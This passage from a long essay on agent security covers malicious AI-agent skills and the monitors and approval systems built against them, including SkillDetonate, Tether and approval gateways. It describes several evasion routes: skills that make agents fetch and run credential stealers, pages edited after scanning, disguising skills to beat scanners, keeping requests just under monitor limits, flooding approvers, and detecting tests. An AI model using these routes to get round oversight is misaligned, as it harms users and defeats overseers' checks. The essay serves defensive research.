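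The new prices soon became outdated. Swende (2019), in *EIP 1884*, proposed further increases because the stored data had grown and reading it took more work. ChainSecurity lists the changes, including a rise in SLOAD from 200 to 800. Ethereum's *EIP-2929* later introduced separate prices for the first read of an item in a transaction and for repeated reads, which take the node less work. The amount of work also depends on the system running the code. Buterin (2024), in *EIP-7667*, notes that the prices of hash functions reflected the time they take on an ordinary processor, and that they are far too low for systems that must produce a cryptographic proof of each run. Silva (2026), in *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904*, uses measured running times to choose which instructions' prices to raise next.

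### Operating-system quotas and cheap harm

Since 2008, Linux has had control groups, or cgroups, which provide the kind of operating-system support that D'Agents lacked. An administrator puts a program and every process it starts into a group, then sets limits for the whole group. Many older Unix limits applied to each process separately, so a program could get around them by starting more processes.

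When a group exceeds a limit, the response depends on the resource. If a group is limited to half a processor, the kernel (the core of the operating system) lets it run for, say, 50 milliseconds in every 100 and then pauses it. It can slow a group's disk reads in the same way. If a group needs more memory than its limit and the kernel can't free any, the kernel usually kills one of the group's processes. Container software, which many agent sandboxes use, relies on cgroups to stop one program from taking resources the others need.

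None of these limits takes account of what an action does. In June 2016, someone took more than 3 million ether from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as an Ethereum contract. A flaw let the attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly before the contract updated its records. The attacker paid for the gas, so the metering did not stop the withdrawals.

Correct prices wouldn't have helped, because the withdrawals took little computation to process. Theft of information, which Jansen and Karygiannis list as a threat alongside overloading, also takes little computation, so correct prices wouldn't prevent it either. Telescript controlled access to data through a separate mechanism, which verified the person or organisation each agent represented. A place could use this identity to decide whether to admit the agent and what to let it do with the data there.

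Token caps for today's language-model agents have the same gap. The invoice agent uses about as many tokens and tool calls to pay €1,900 to a fraudster as to pay a real supplier. A cap on the money it pays out comes closer to measuring the harm, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending the whole list of bank accounts to an outsider in one message.

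## 2012 to 2026: reviewed software that misbehaved after approval

A program can steal without exceeding a resource cap, so companies that distribute other people's software have mostly tried to keep harmful programs out by reviewing them first. Mobile app stores are the largest example. In February 2012 Google announced Bouncer, an automated service that ran the apps in its Android store in a sandbox on Google's own computers and looked for malicious behaviour. Google reported that potentially malicious downloads had fallen by 40% from the first half of 2011 to the second.

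Researchers soon showed that apps could pass review and misbehave later. In mid-2012 Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller demonstrated that an app could act one way in Bouncer's tests and another way on a phone. In 2013 Tielei Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech got an app approved for Apple's store, then made it take photographs and send messages, which it had not done during review. They tried this only on their own devices.

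Google responded in 2013 by barring apps from replacing their own code except through the store's update system. In April 2014 it also extended Verify Apps, a feature that had checked apps at installation, to keep checking them on the phone afterwards. The store continued to review new apps.

### Malicious skills in the marketplaces

Skills for AI agents had the same problem within months of Anthropic introducing them in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. By January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues could collect 98,380 skills from two community-run registries for *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). The registries mostly found skills by crawling public code repositories, and neither vetted them centrally. An installed skill typically runs with all of its user's permissions.

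According to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026), the security company ESET had scanned 60,000 unique AI skills by March 2026 and almost 900,000 by May. The number it judged malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, while the share fell from about 1% to a third of 1%. Some of this growth may reflect wider scanning by ESET rather than new skills.

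In early 2026, an attack called ClawHavoc hit ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that the security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found that 341 were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign. The ClawHavoc skills instructed agents to download and run a program that collected browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

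In February 2026 ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills judged "benign", adds a warning to those judged suspicious and blocks downloads of those judged malicious. It also rescans all active skills every day, in case a clean one has turned malicious. As part of the scan, a language model reads the package and summarises what the skill does, such as running outside code or opening sensitive files, regardless of what the skill's description claims (VirusTotal, 2026).

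OpenClaw's developers warned that this would not catch everything, because a skill that does harm through plain-language instructions matches no known virus. Liu and colleagues identified 632 separate security problems in the malicious skills they confirmed, 532 of them in the written instructions. By October 2026 VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills for the third part of a series on the subject, according to its article *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

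### How many flagged skills were harmful

Suspicious text is easier to find than proof of harm, so Liu and colleagues began with a static check for 14 suspicious patterns, assisted by a language model that read the written instructions. This check flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills. The researchers then ran each flagged skill several times in an isolated container baited with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic, file accesses and system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system).

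In 762 cases, the researchers observed suspicious behavior, such as a fake key leaving the container. Two researchers examined each case by hand and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One actor was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills. The registries removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of the researchers' report.

That left 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious. Most were legitimate tools, including password managers, diagnostic programs and security-testing software. A password manager has to read passwords, and security-testing software has to do some of what an attacker would do. A marketplace that blocked every skill that acted suspiciously in its sandbox would have blocked all 762, nearly five for each one the researchers confirmed as malicious.

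Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 skills, a tenth of those that had been flagged but had no confirmed attack. Of these, 4.9% were legitimate security tools, 93.2% contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the 60-second runs, and 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the sample is typical, they missed about 80 of these multi-session attacks while confirming 157 attacks, and did not determine the purpose of some 3,850 skills. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that had passed the static check.

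Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills from major marketplaces. It also reports that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security issue, though such an issue doesn't prove that the skill's author meant harm.

| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
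|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 payloads | 1.9%, if each was in a different skill |
| ESET, May 2026 | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The highest share is about 75 times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from the standard of proof, since Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it behaved harmfully in a trial run and two reviewers agreed. A single campaign can also account for most of the malicious skills in a small marketplace. Without the 335 skills attributed to ClawHavoc, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills in 2,522, or 0.24%. So none of these percentages is a stable estimate of the risk of installing a skill.

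### Content that changed after the scan

In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed that a skill can be harmless when scanned and become harmful later (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR published a skill for building web pages that contained nothing harmful itself but referred the agent to a set-up page on a site AIR controlled. At first, that page led to genuine documentation. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and a popular collection of skills accepted it after a few days.

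Once people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page. Agents that read the page then found an instruction to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's e-mail address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this figure, and AIR was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills. The weakness doesn't depend on the number. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill through its public records and found no malicious code in the approved file. That file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

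ClawHub's daily rescan would not solve this problem by itself. Like the approved files in Hossen's repositories, the skill's files are the same before and after the change, so a scanner that reads only those files will return the same result every day. Scanning the linked page too would help only until somebody edits it again. Google's rule for phone apps is also hard to apply here. A store can forbid an app to replace its own code, but an agent may treat any page it reads as an instruction. A comparable rule would have to stop skills from sending agents to outside pages, which would exclude many legitimate skills.

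TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers research by the security firm Zenity Labs into criminals who copied existing skills, released the copies, and later added code that stole login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although that figure doesn't show how many people ran a harmful version.

A skill can become harmful without its author's involvement. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, September 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found web addresses, apparently included in the skills only as examples, that now sent some visitors to scams. A review of the authors' intentions would have correctly cleared these skills.

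### How SkillDetonate works

Static scanners have trouble even with skills that are malicious from the start. In *Cloak and Detonate* (July 2026), Ji, Xu and colleagues reported that each of eight scanners could miss more than 90% of the malicious skills it had previously flagged once those skills were disguised. They therefore built SkillDetonate, which judges a skill by its effects rather than its appearance. To steal a password, for example, a skill must cause some program to read the password and send it somewhere, however harmless the skill's text looks.

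SkillDetonate gives the skill to an ordinary coding agent inside a sandbox. The agent follows the skill's instructions much as a user's agent would, while a recorder below it logs the system calls. SkillDetonate bases its verdict on these logs rather than asking the agent whether the skill seems malicious, so text that convinces the agent the skill is safe doesn't help the skill pass.

Some skills include a script that writes new instructions when the skill runs. SkillDetonate therefore counts any file a skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill, along with the files it came with. If a new file contains written instructions, SkillDetonate passes them to the agent in the same session, and the agent carries them out as it would the original ones. Ji and colleagues call this "on-demand closure lift".

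The sandbox also controls what the agent and its programs can read. The skill's own files open normally. If a program opens a file listed as sensitive, such as a login key, it receives a marker like "#data1" instead of the contents. For any other file outside the skill's folder, the sandbox reports that the file doesn't exist.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants to test a skill that improves the layout of reports, and has put its file of suppliers' bank accounts on the sensitive list. The skill tells the trial agent to open the file, and the agent receives the marker "#data1". If the agent later puts "#data1" into a message, the marker must have come from that file, because nothing else in the sandbox contains it. Ordinary data tracking can't establish this, because nobody can follow a piece of information through the inside of a language model.

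The skill might instead have a script compress the list, making the marker unreadable, and pass the result to a second program to send out. SkillDetonate can still follow the data because it uses system calls to build a graph of programs and files. A program that reads a marked file becomes marked, as does every file it writes afterwards. In this example, the mark passes from the list to the script, then to the compressed file and the program that sends it. This works even if the data is compressed or encrypted, because the tracking depends on which programs read and wrote each file, not on matching text. If a single program changes and sends the data without writing a file, SkillDetonate tracks it by marking values inside the program.

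This method can overestimate what has leaked. If a program reads the bank-account list and then writes an unrelated file, the method still marks that file. Schneider's monitors had a similar weakness.

SkillDetonate applies two policies to the record:

- Confidentiality: data from a sensitive file must not reach an outside address unless that address is on an approved list.
- Integrity: once the agent has read the skill, anything it writes on the skill's behalf must stay in approved folders. The skill also must not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source.

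The integrity policy covers attacks that steal nothing, such as a skill that deletes a user's documents or plants a program for later use. Both policies depend on lists that someone has to draw up. If the company forgot to list its bank-account file as sensitive, the sandbox would report that the file didn't exist, and there would be no theft of it for SkillDetonate to detect.

### Detection, false alarms and cost

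Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious and 50 harmless benchmark skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms, for a total of 600. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the 450 malicious versions, which the paper's abstract rounds to 97%. The main results table gives a lower average of 94.8% because it includes a fourth form, a disguise from another research group, on which detection was 89.3%. The ablation, in which the researchers removed one mechanism at a time, should be compared with the 96.7% figure because both cover the same three forms.

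| Version of SkillDetonate | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without data tracking | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without following instructions that appear during the run | 74.7% | 0.7% |

Data tracking mainly reduces SkillDetonate's false positives and hardly affects how many attacks it finds. Without it, SkillDetonate can detect that a skill opened a sensitive file or a network connection, but not whether data passed from one to the other, and false positives rise from 2% to 16%. Following new instructions mainly helps SkillDetonate find attacks. When Ji and colleagues switched it off, detection of skills whose harmful instructions appear only during the run fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

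The researchers also tested SkillDetonate on 622 malicious skills found in the wild. It detected 87.6% in their original form and 87.3% on average across the original and disguised forms. The researchers had started with 703 skills but dropped 81 whose harmful effect they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. That choice favours SkillDetonate. If it had missed all 81, its detection rate for the original skills would have been about 78%.

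A static scanner from Cisco did better on the same wild skills in their original form, where it scored 98.6%, but it lost most of that ability when the skills were disguised. The scanner takes about 21 seconds per skill, and SkillDetonate takes 153. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping static scanners as a fast first filter, without treating a pass as proof of safety.

The 2% false-positive rate also calls for caution because it represents 3 false alarms in 150 tests. On the 50 harmless skills in their original form, SkillDetonate and Cisco's scanner each raised one false alarm, and a plain language-model reviewer raised none. SkillDetonate's overall rate was lower than both because it raised fewer false alarms on harmless skills that the researchers had disguised.

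Even a 2% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If SkillDetonate had checked all 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection and performed as it did on the benchmark, it would have flagged about 150 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills and nearly 2,000 others. Some of the others may have been attacks the study missed, but a marketplace would still have to examine well over a thousand harmless skills by hand, or block them.

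Time also matters if the marketplace wants to repeat the check. At 153 seconds per skill, one machine would take about 174 days to scan that collection once. A daily rescan like ClawHub's would need about 174 machines running around the clock. Ji and colleagues present the running time as acceptable for a check that runs once per skill, before installation.

### What the trial run misses

Most of SkillDetonate's misses in the wild occurred because the trial agent read a malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so the recorder had no harmful action to log. The agent may have refused or decided that the instruction didn't apply to its task.

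This makes a cautious agent a poor test subject. Its refusal to follow a harmful instruction in the sandbox prevents no real damage, and it leads to a "safe" verdict for users whose agents may be less careful. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to carry out every instruction in a skill, including those meant for conditions that don't currently hold, and running the test several times with different requests. Both would take more resources, and neither could guarantee that every harmful path had run.

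Other skills did nothing because the sandbox lacked something they needed, such as an account, an access key or a working server. A few exceeded the 15-minute time limit. Ji and colleagues regard these as limits of their test set-up, which a more realistic sandbox could reduce. A skill may also behave well because it, or the agent reading it, detects the test, as apps could with Bouncer.

Ji and colleagues define a malicious skill as one whose own files cause the harm, so their tests don't cover attacks through a page that changes later, as in AIR's demonstration. If SkillDetonate had run AIR's skill before the change, the agent would have found genuine documentation, and a correct verdict could have become wrong within a week.

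SkillDetonate watches behaviour, but it is still an admission check. Someone still has to watch the skill in live use, when the user's own agent follows it and reads whatever the linked pages contain at that moment. A monitor can apply much the same policies during live use. The research system Tether does this by tracking labels on data before an action takes effect. But a live monitor can't replace every secret with a stand-in, because the invoice agent needs a real account number to pay a supplier. A false alarm is also more disruptive in live use, because it interrupts work that somebody is waiting for.

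## 2024 to 2026: rules checked before an agent's action takes effect

A monitor that checks a skill in live use needs rules it can apply before each action takes effect. The earliest such rules for language-model agents came from ordinary access control. Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon that its designers described in 2024, determines whether a user or program may perform a given action on a given resource. A harness can run the same check on every tool call before carrying it out.

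AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. For the invoice agent, a payment request could trigger a rule that applies if the account is missing from the confirmed list, and the response could be to hold the payment and ask a clerk. Progent (Shi and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools an agent may call and which arguments it may pass to them. A Progent policy could allow payments of up to €2,000 to listed accounts and refuse all others.

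Either rule would stop the payment demanded in the fraudulent invoice's small print. But *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classes AgentSpec, Progent and Cedar as stateless, meaning that they check each call without a record of earlier ones.

### What a rule without memory misses

Suppose the invoice agent makes 500 payments of €1,900 in one night. Each is below the clerk's threshold of €2,000, so no rule about single payments stops them, and the company loses €950,000. A lower threshold would reduce the loss, but the agent could still make many payments below it.

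Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, argues that whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the agent did before. A checker without that history lacks the information it needs, and adjusting its thresholds cannot make up for this. In Schneider's terms, the company wants a rule about the whole run, so the monitor has to keep some state, as a security automaton does.

Fernandez's protocol gives each request a risk score and raises the score when similar requests accumulate. In one test, an agent sent 500 transfer requests that were all valid individually. A stateless checker with the same scoring approved all 500. The protocol let 2 run without review, began escalating after 3 actions and refused everything after 11. The stateless checker was bound to approve every request because it keeps no record of earlier ones, so the test illustrates why that record matters but gives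 little evidence of how well the protocol works. Comparing the protocol with a simple daily cap would have been a harder test.

Memory can also introduce errors. An earlier version of the protocol counted all of an agent's actions together, so a burst of harmless activity in one place could lead it to refuse an important action elsewhere. The newer version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, permission and resource. When several agents made the same requests on one resource, each got exactly two approved actions, so ten agents would get twenty. Fernandez counts this as a success because the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents. A company trying to limit its spending might prefer one allowance shared by all the agents, as Telescript required for an agent and its copies.

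An agent that knows the scoring formula can also keep every request just below the limits. Fernandez therefore monitors how often requests trigger the limits. If refusals suddenly stop, the agent may have started behaving well, or it may have adapted to the rules.

The calculation takes less than a microsecond, but the checker must also fetch the history. When Fernandez made each lookup take 5 milliseconds, throughput fell from 920,000 to 470 decisions a second, which would still be more than enough for one company's invoices.

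Counting similar requests doesn't help if the danger is in a file's contents. For example, an agent might upload a report, copy confidential data into it, and then upload it again. The two requests are identical, and the number of uploads is harmless.

### Tether's trial run for each command

The invoice agent has a few tools with clear purposes, but coding agents usually have a command line. One command can start a script that reads, changes and sends many files, and the command's text may show little of this. If the harness runs the command to find out what it does, the script may send the data before the monitor can block it.

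Tether, a research system from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, gives every command a trial run:

1. Tether starts the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the real files, but all its changes go into a scratch folder.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including reading, copying, uploading a file and gaining administrator rights.
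4. The monitor checks each abstract action against the policy and updates its labels.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

Edit automata cannot hold back an action whose result the program needs. Tether's disposable layer solves part of this problem by letting a command write a file and read it back before anyone has approved the change. Network requests are harder because the command may need a reply from outside. The proxy therefore decides on each request while the command is still running, based on the actions so far. Once the proxy has forwarded a request, discarding the layer can't bring back the data that was sent.

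The translation in step 3 relies on simple assumptions. If a program has read no files and then writes one, Tether records a "write". If it has read one file, Tether records a "copy", and if it has read several, a "concatenation". If the program sends something over the network, Tether records an upload of every file it has read. If the program prints something to the screen, Tether assumes that the agent has read all the files the program has read, because the output goes back to the model.

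Like SkillDetonate, Tether assumes that anything a program writes may derive from everything it has read. This over-approximation, as Sistla and colleagues call it, causes some false alarms.

### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues explain the labels with three commands. A company has an inventory file, `data/servers.csv`, that must not reach GitHub, an outside site where developers store code. The agent also keeps a harmless status report, `scratch/report.txt`, which it may upload there. Tether starts with the inventory labelled "Sensitive" and the report labelled "Public". The simplified rule concerns only uploads:

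`on uploadNet(src, dest): allow if σ(src) ⊑ Public, otherwise deny`

Here, *src* is the file, *dest* is the destination and *σ(src)* is the current label on the file's contents. The symbol ⊑ means "no more restricted than". The rule therefore lets the agent upload a file only while the file is labelled "Public".

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
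|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report, GitHub) | Public | Allowed | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allowed, since no rule forbids it | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | Denied | Sensitive |

The upload commands are the same, character for character, and so are the abstract actions that Tether infers from them. A stateless rule has to allow both or deny both. Tether can tell them apart because the copy in between changed the report's label:

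`σ(dest) := σ(src) ⊔ loc(dest)`

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both labels it combines, and *loc(dest)* is a label on the location of the folder that receives the copy. In this example that location is labeled "Public", so the report takes the inventory's label. The rule ignores the old label on the report's contents because the copy replaces them. If the agent later copied a public file over the report, the report's label would return to "Public". Appending keeps the old contents, so their label counts too.

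The agent might copy the inventory to a temporary file and then copy that file over the report. Each copy keeps the label, so the same rule still blocks the upload. The agent can upload another status page copied from a public template.

Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, a system that Amazon introduced in August 2026 to add rules about past events to Cedar. Dogwood keeps a log of actions but no labels on files, so its rules have to reconstruct each route from the log. A direct copy needs one rule, a route with one temporary file needs another, and a longer route needs a further rule. With *m* kinds of copying action and routes of up to *k* copies, the policy needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, which is 120 for three kinds and up to four copies. A broad rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory would catch every route, but it would also block the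 harmless status page.

Dogwood also looks back over only a limited period, at most 24 hours by default. Sistla and colleagues wrote these Dogwood rules themselves. They did not run the two systems against each other, because Amazon's sandbox for Dogwood couldn't execute the arbitrary programs in their tests.

### The agent's own memory, and what the proofs cover

Tether keeps another label for the agent's context, the text the model has received during the run. Displaying the inventory raises this label to "Sensitive", but copying the inventory leaves it unchanged, because the model never receives the contents. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the restriction on the agent's context.

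The fuller version of the upload rule checks both the file's label and the context's. An agent that has displayed the inventory cannot upload even a public status page, though it still can if it has only copied the inventory. Sistla and colleagues want users to be able to let an agent inspect the inventory and upload harmless reports, but this rule allows both only if the inventory's contents stay out of the agent's context. The restriction resembles the invoice agent's "exposed" state. None of Tether's current actions lowers the context label again, though its designers say they could add one that does.

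Files and data are also labelled by how trustworthy they are. In the test policy, an agent that has received untrusted data can't gain administrator rights afterwards. This limits the damage from a prompt injection without trying to recognise the malicious text.

The complete test policy has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions, so a mistake could easily go unnoticed. Sistla and colleagues wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved seven guarantees for runs of any length, including that data labelled "Secret" never enters the context of an agent that started without such data. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checked them, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

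This partly meets Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to prove correct. However, the proofs start from the abstract actions, so if Tether misses one way of copying a file, the monitor will work correctly from a wrong label. The operating system, tracer, proxy and translation step also have to work, which nobody has proved.

The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated sequences of file operations and with a language model instructed to get past the monitor. These tests revealed gaps, such as hard links, which give one file a second name. On ten small tasks, the model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether. The model could use only actions Tether was designed to track.

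### Tether and Auto Mode on the same runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of realistic software tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a harmful goal alongside its ordinary task. They also gave the runs to Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature in which a second language model reviews proposed commands. They used an open-source implementation of Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with the default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

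| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmful runs blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: harmful runs blocked | LinuxArena: harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

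Tether's lead comes mostly from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but blocked only a third as many harmless runs as Tether, which some companies might consider an acceptable tradeoff. Auto Mode had particular trouble with harmful actions inside scripts, since the command that starts a script doesn't show what the script does. It also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

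The 100% applies only to "in scope" runs, in which every action happened in the foreground, the tracer could record it, and Tether had a model of what it did. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, runs they could not replay from start to finish, and runs that needed outside services they couldn't imitate.

Monitors of this kind can't detect some attacks. An agent allowed to edit a program can insert a harmful line using the same system calls as a harmless edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a person or another language model to examine the content. For background processes and databases, they tested a stricter policy that blocks the activity or asks the user. It could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, but it doesn't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. The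 false-positive rates in the table don't include this stricter policy, which could often interrupt harmless work in software that depends on a database.

A language model drafted the policy, and the researchers also tested each draft on runs from the benchmarks, revising it until it kept the seven guarantees without blocking too many harmless runs. They report no test on runs set aside from this process, so Tether may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. They did set each task's labels and permissions using only the description of the ordinary task, not the harmful goal.

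Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected system files that the task hadn't called for, sometimes during the installation of a software package. Another 7 involved undeclared outside sites. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct, although a user whose installation failed would probably disagree. They suggest that the system could ask the user instead of refusing. Excluding these 57, Tether mistakenly blocked 17 of 1,590 harmless runs, about 1.1%.

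The remaining 17 show the drawback of over-approximation. A command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including secret ones, even if it prints nothing from them. Tether has to treat the agent as having read the secrets, so it blocks later actions that would have been harmless. Better rules can't fix this, because the system calls don't show which contents the program used. The tracing also slowed the experiments, and the researchers plan to replace the tracer with a faster one.

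### Approvals that no longer fit the case

Tether produces its verdict while the command is running. When an action needs a person's approval, hours or days may pass before it happens, and the facts may change in the meantime.

Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. A payment system that checks only whether the claim was approved will still pay it.

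Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the amount with the limit again would catch this. The problem in their commercial property example is harder to catch. A senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines and approves the policy, and then an inspector reports a fourth. Repeating the check would still confirm that a senior underwriter approved the policy, even though the underwriter never considered the fourth exception.

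Their system separates the approval, which is a recorded decision, from the allowance, which is permission to act on it now. The system stores the facts, evidence, rules and authority behind each decision. If any of these changes, the allowance lapses and the system decides again. Changing a figure back doesn't revive the old allowance. Just before the payment, the software that holds the payment credentials checks that the allowance is still valid. No new event may enter the record between this check and the payment.

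In the 42-case replay, this caught the outdated approvals but raised the share of proposed actions that needed a human decision from 5 of 43 to 14 of 43. The system also held one of the 15 clean cases because the amount had changed, even though it remained within the same limit.

The result also depends on which facts the system links to a decision. In a separate test of five cases, Bhadane and colleagues added 10 to 20 irrelevant events to each case while an allowance was waiting. A version that treated every change to the case file as relevant made 74 new decisions and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily. The version with a list of relevant facts made no new decisions and cancelled no allowances. But if someone leaves a relevant fact off the list, an outdated approval remains valid. The researchers wrote both the cases and the lists, so their tests can't show how often this would happen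 in a real company.

### Approving the exact call

An approval can also fail when the case stays the same but the action changes. If a clerk approves "the payment" and the system records only that the agent may continue, the agent could change the account number before the payment goes out.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined how common agent frameworks handle approvals. They could measure the link between approval and action for eight mechanisms. Three executed only the call the approver had accepted, one did so with a gap, and four let the call change after approval. These results cover the frameworks' built-in approval features, and a careful developer can add protection.

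The proposed fix is a gateway on a machine that the agent can't reach. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which converts it to a standard form, stores it and computes a hash. The gateway then displays the stored call's recipient, amount and other arguments on the user's phone. Any explanation the agent adds appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. If the user agrees, the phone signs a message that includes the hash. The gateway then executes the stored call once, and if the agent submits different arguments, nothing runs.

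In scripted tests, changes made to a call after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the run or session, and never succeeded with the gateway. Kodathala and colleagues say they expected the gateway result because the gateway cannot execute the altered call under the old approval.

Their tests of what the approver sees are more informative. The researchers asked 15 language models to act as approvers for 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests. When the models received only the agent's description, they refused 30% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. When they received the gateway's display, they refused 98% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones. Most of the refusals of harmless requests cited dummy text that the researchers had used in place of real message contents. Without those refusals, the rate for harmless requests would have been about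 2%.

No people took part, so these figures don't measure how carefully a busy clerk would read the display. In another part of the study, agents that flooded a simulated human approver with requests got a harmful one approved in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on the number of requests. The separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy display on the agent's own computer, but the tests did not include attacks on that display.

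The gateway and the allowance address different failures. In the insurance case, the gateway would ensure that the company pays exactly the $4,800 it approved, even though the payment now needs senior review. An allowance that lapses when the new estimate arrives would hold the payment, but it would stop a substitution only if it also named the payee and amount. A company that lets payments wait for approval therefore needs both the gateway and the allowance.

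### Credentials and services acquired during a run

Even a current approval of the exact call may not cover what the call returns. Suppose the invoice agent has permission to open an account with a currency-exchange service to pay a foreign supplier. The company approved the account, the price and the provider, but the access key the service returns might also allow withdrawals to any bank account.

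*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a rented computer with read-only access. The payment and delivery are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credentials. A spending limit can't detect this, and it is even less useful when the resource is free. For example, an agent allowed one helper could register four free ones under different names. After a refund, the budget can also be misleading, because the money is returned but the old credential still works.

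Their system treats the use of a new resource as a separate decision from its purchase:

- It first puts the resource in quarantine. A broker, a program between the agent and the provider, keeps the key in a vault and gives the agent nothing usable.
- It then resolves what the resource can do. The broker asks the provider for the actual permissions and does not rely on the order or the product description. If the answer is missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine.
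- It activates the resource only if these permissions fit the task's limits together with everything the agent already has. The limits might allow a key that reads private data or a key that publishes to the web, but not both.

After activation, the agent receives a handle, which is a reference it can use only through the broker. Each protected use also needs a single-use permit, which the broker checks again when the agent acts, in case the resource or the rules have changed.

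Zhu and Wang tested the logic on 60 cases they had built to pass six simpler checks, including one on the amount spent and one on the scope of the agent's login. The cases covered five kinds of resource, such as credentials, computing environments and new agents. The logic accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, while the simpler checks accepted all 60. The test shows that the simpler checks can't detect some unsafe cases, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail.

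Another test connected the tool-calling components of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, to local software containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The test used fixed requests instead of actions chosen by a language model, and it involved no outside provider. The other tests used stand-ins for credentials and accounts, so they don't show how the system would work with a real cloud service.

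Getting reliable information from providers may be the harder part. Zhu and Wang listed 39 items of information needed for an activation decision and looked for them in 32 extracts from public protocols and one benchmark. Of the 1,248 combinations of extract and item, 1,230 had no usable entry. A company would therefore need its own way of finding out what each provider's resources can do.

The design also requires that the raw key never reach the agent. The system does not allow a resource if the provider can deliver its key only to the agent directly and no gateway can block the key's use until activation. The system's guarantees cover only resources that pass through the broker, so they would not apply to a key that the agent obtained with an ordinary shell command.

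## 2025 to 2026: which actions a monitor sees, and how often it is wrong

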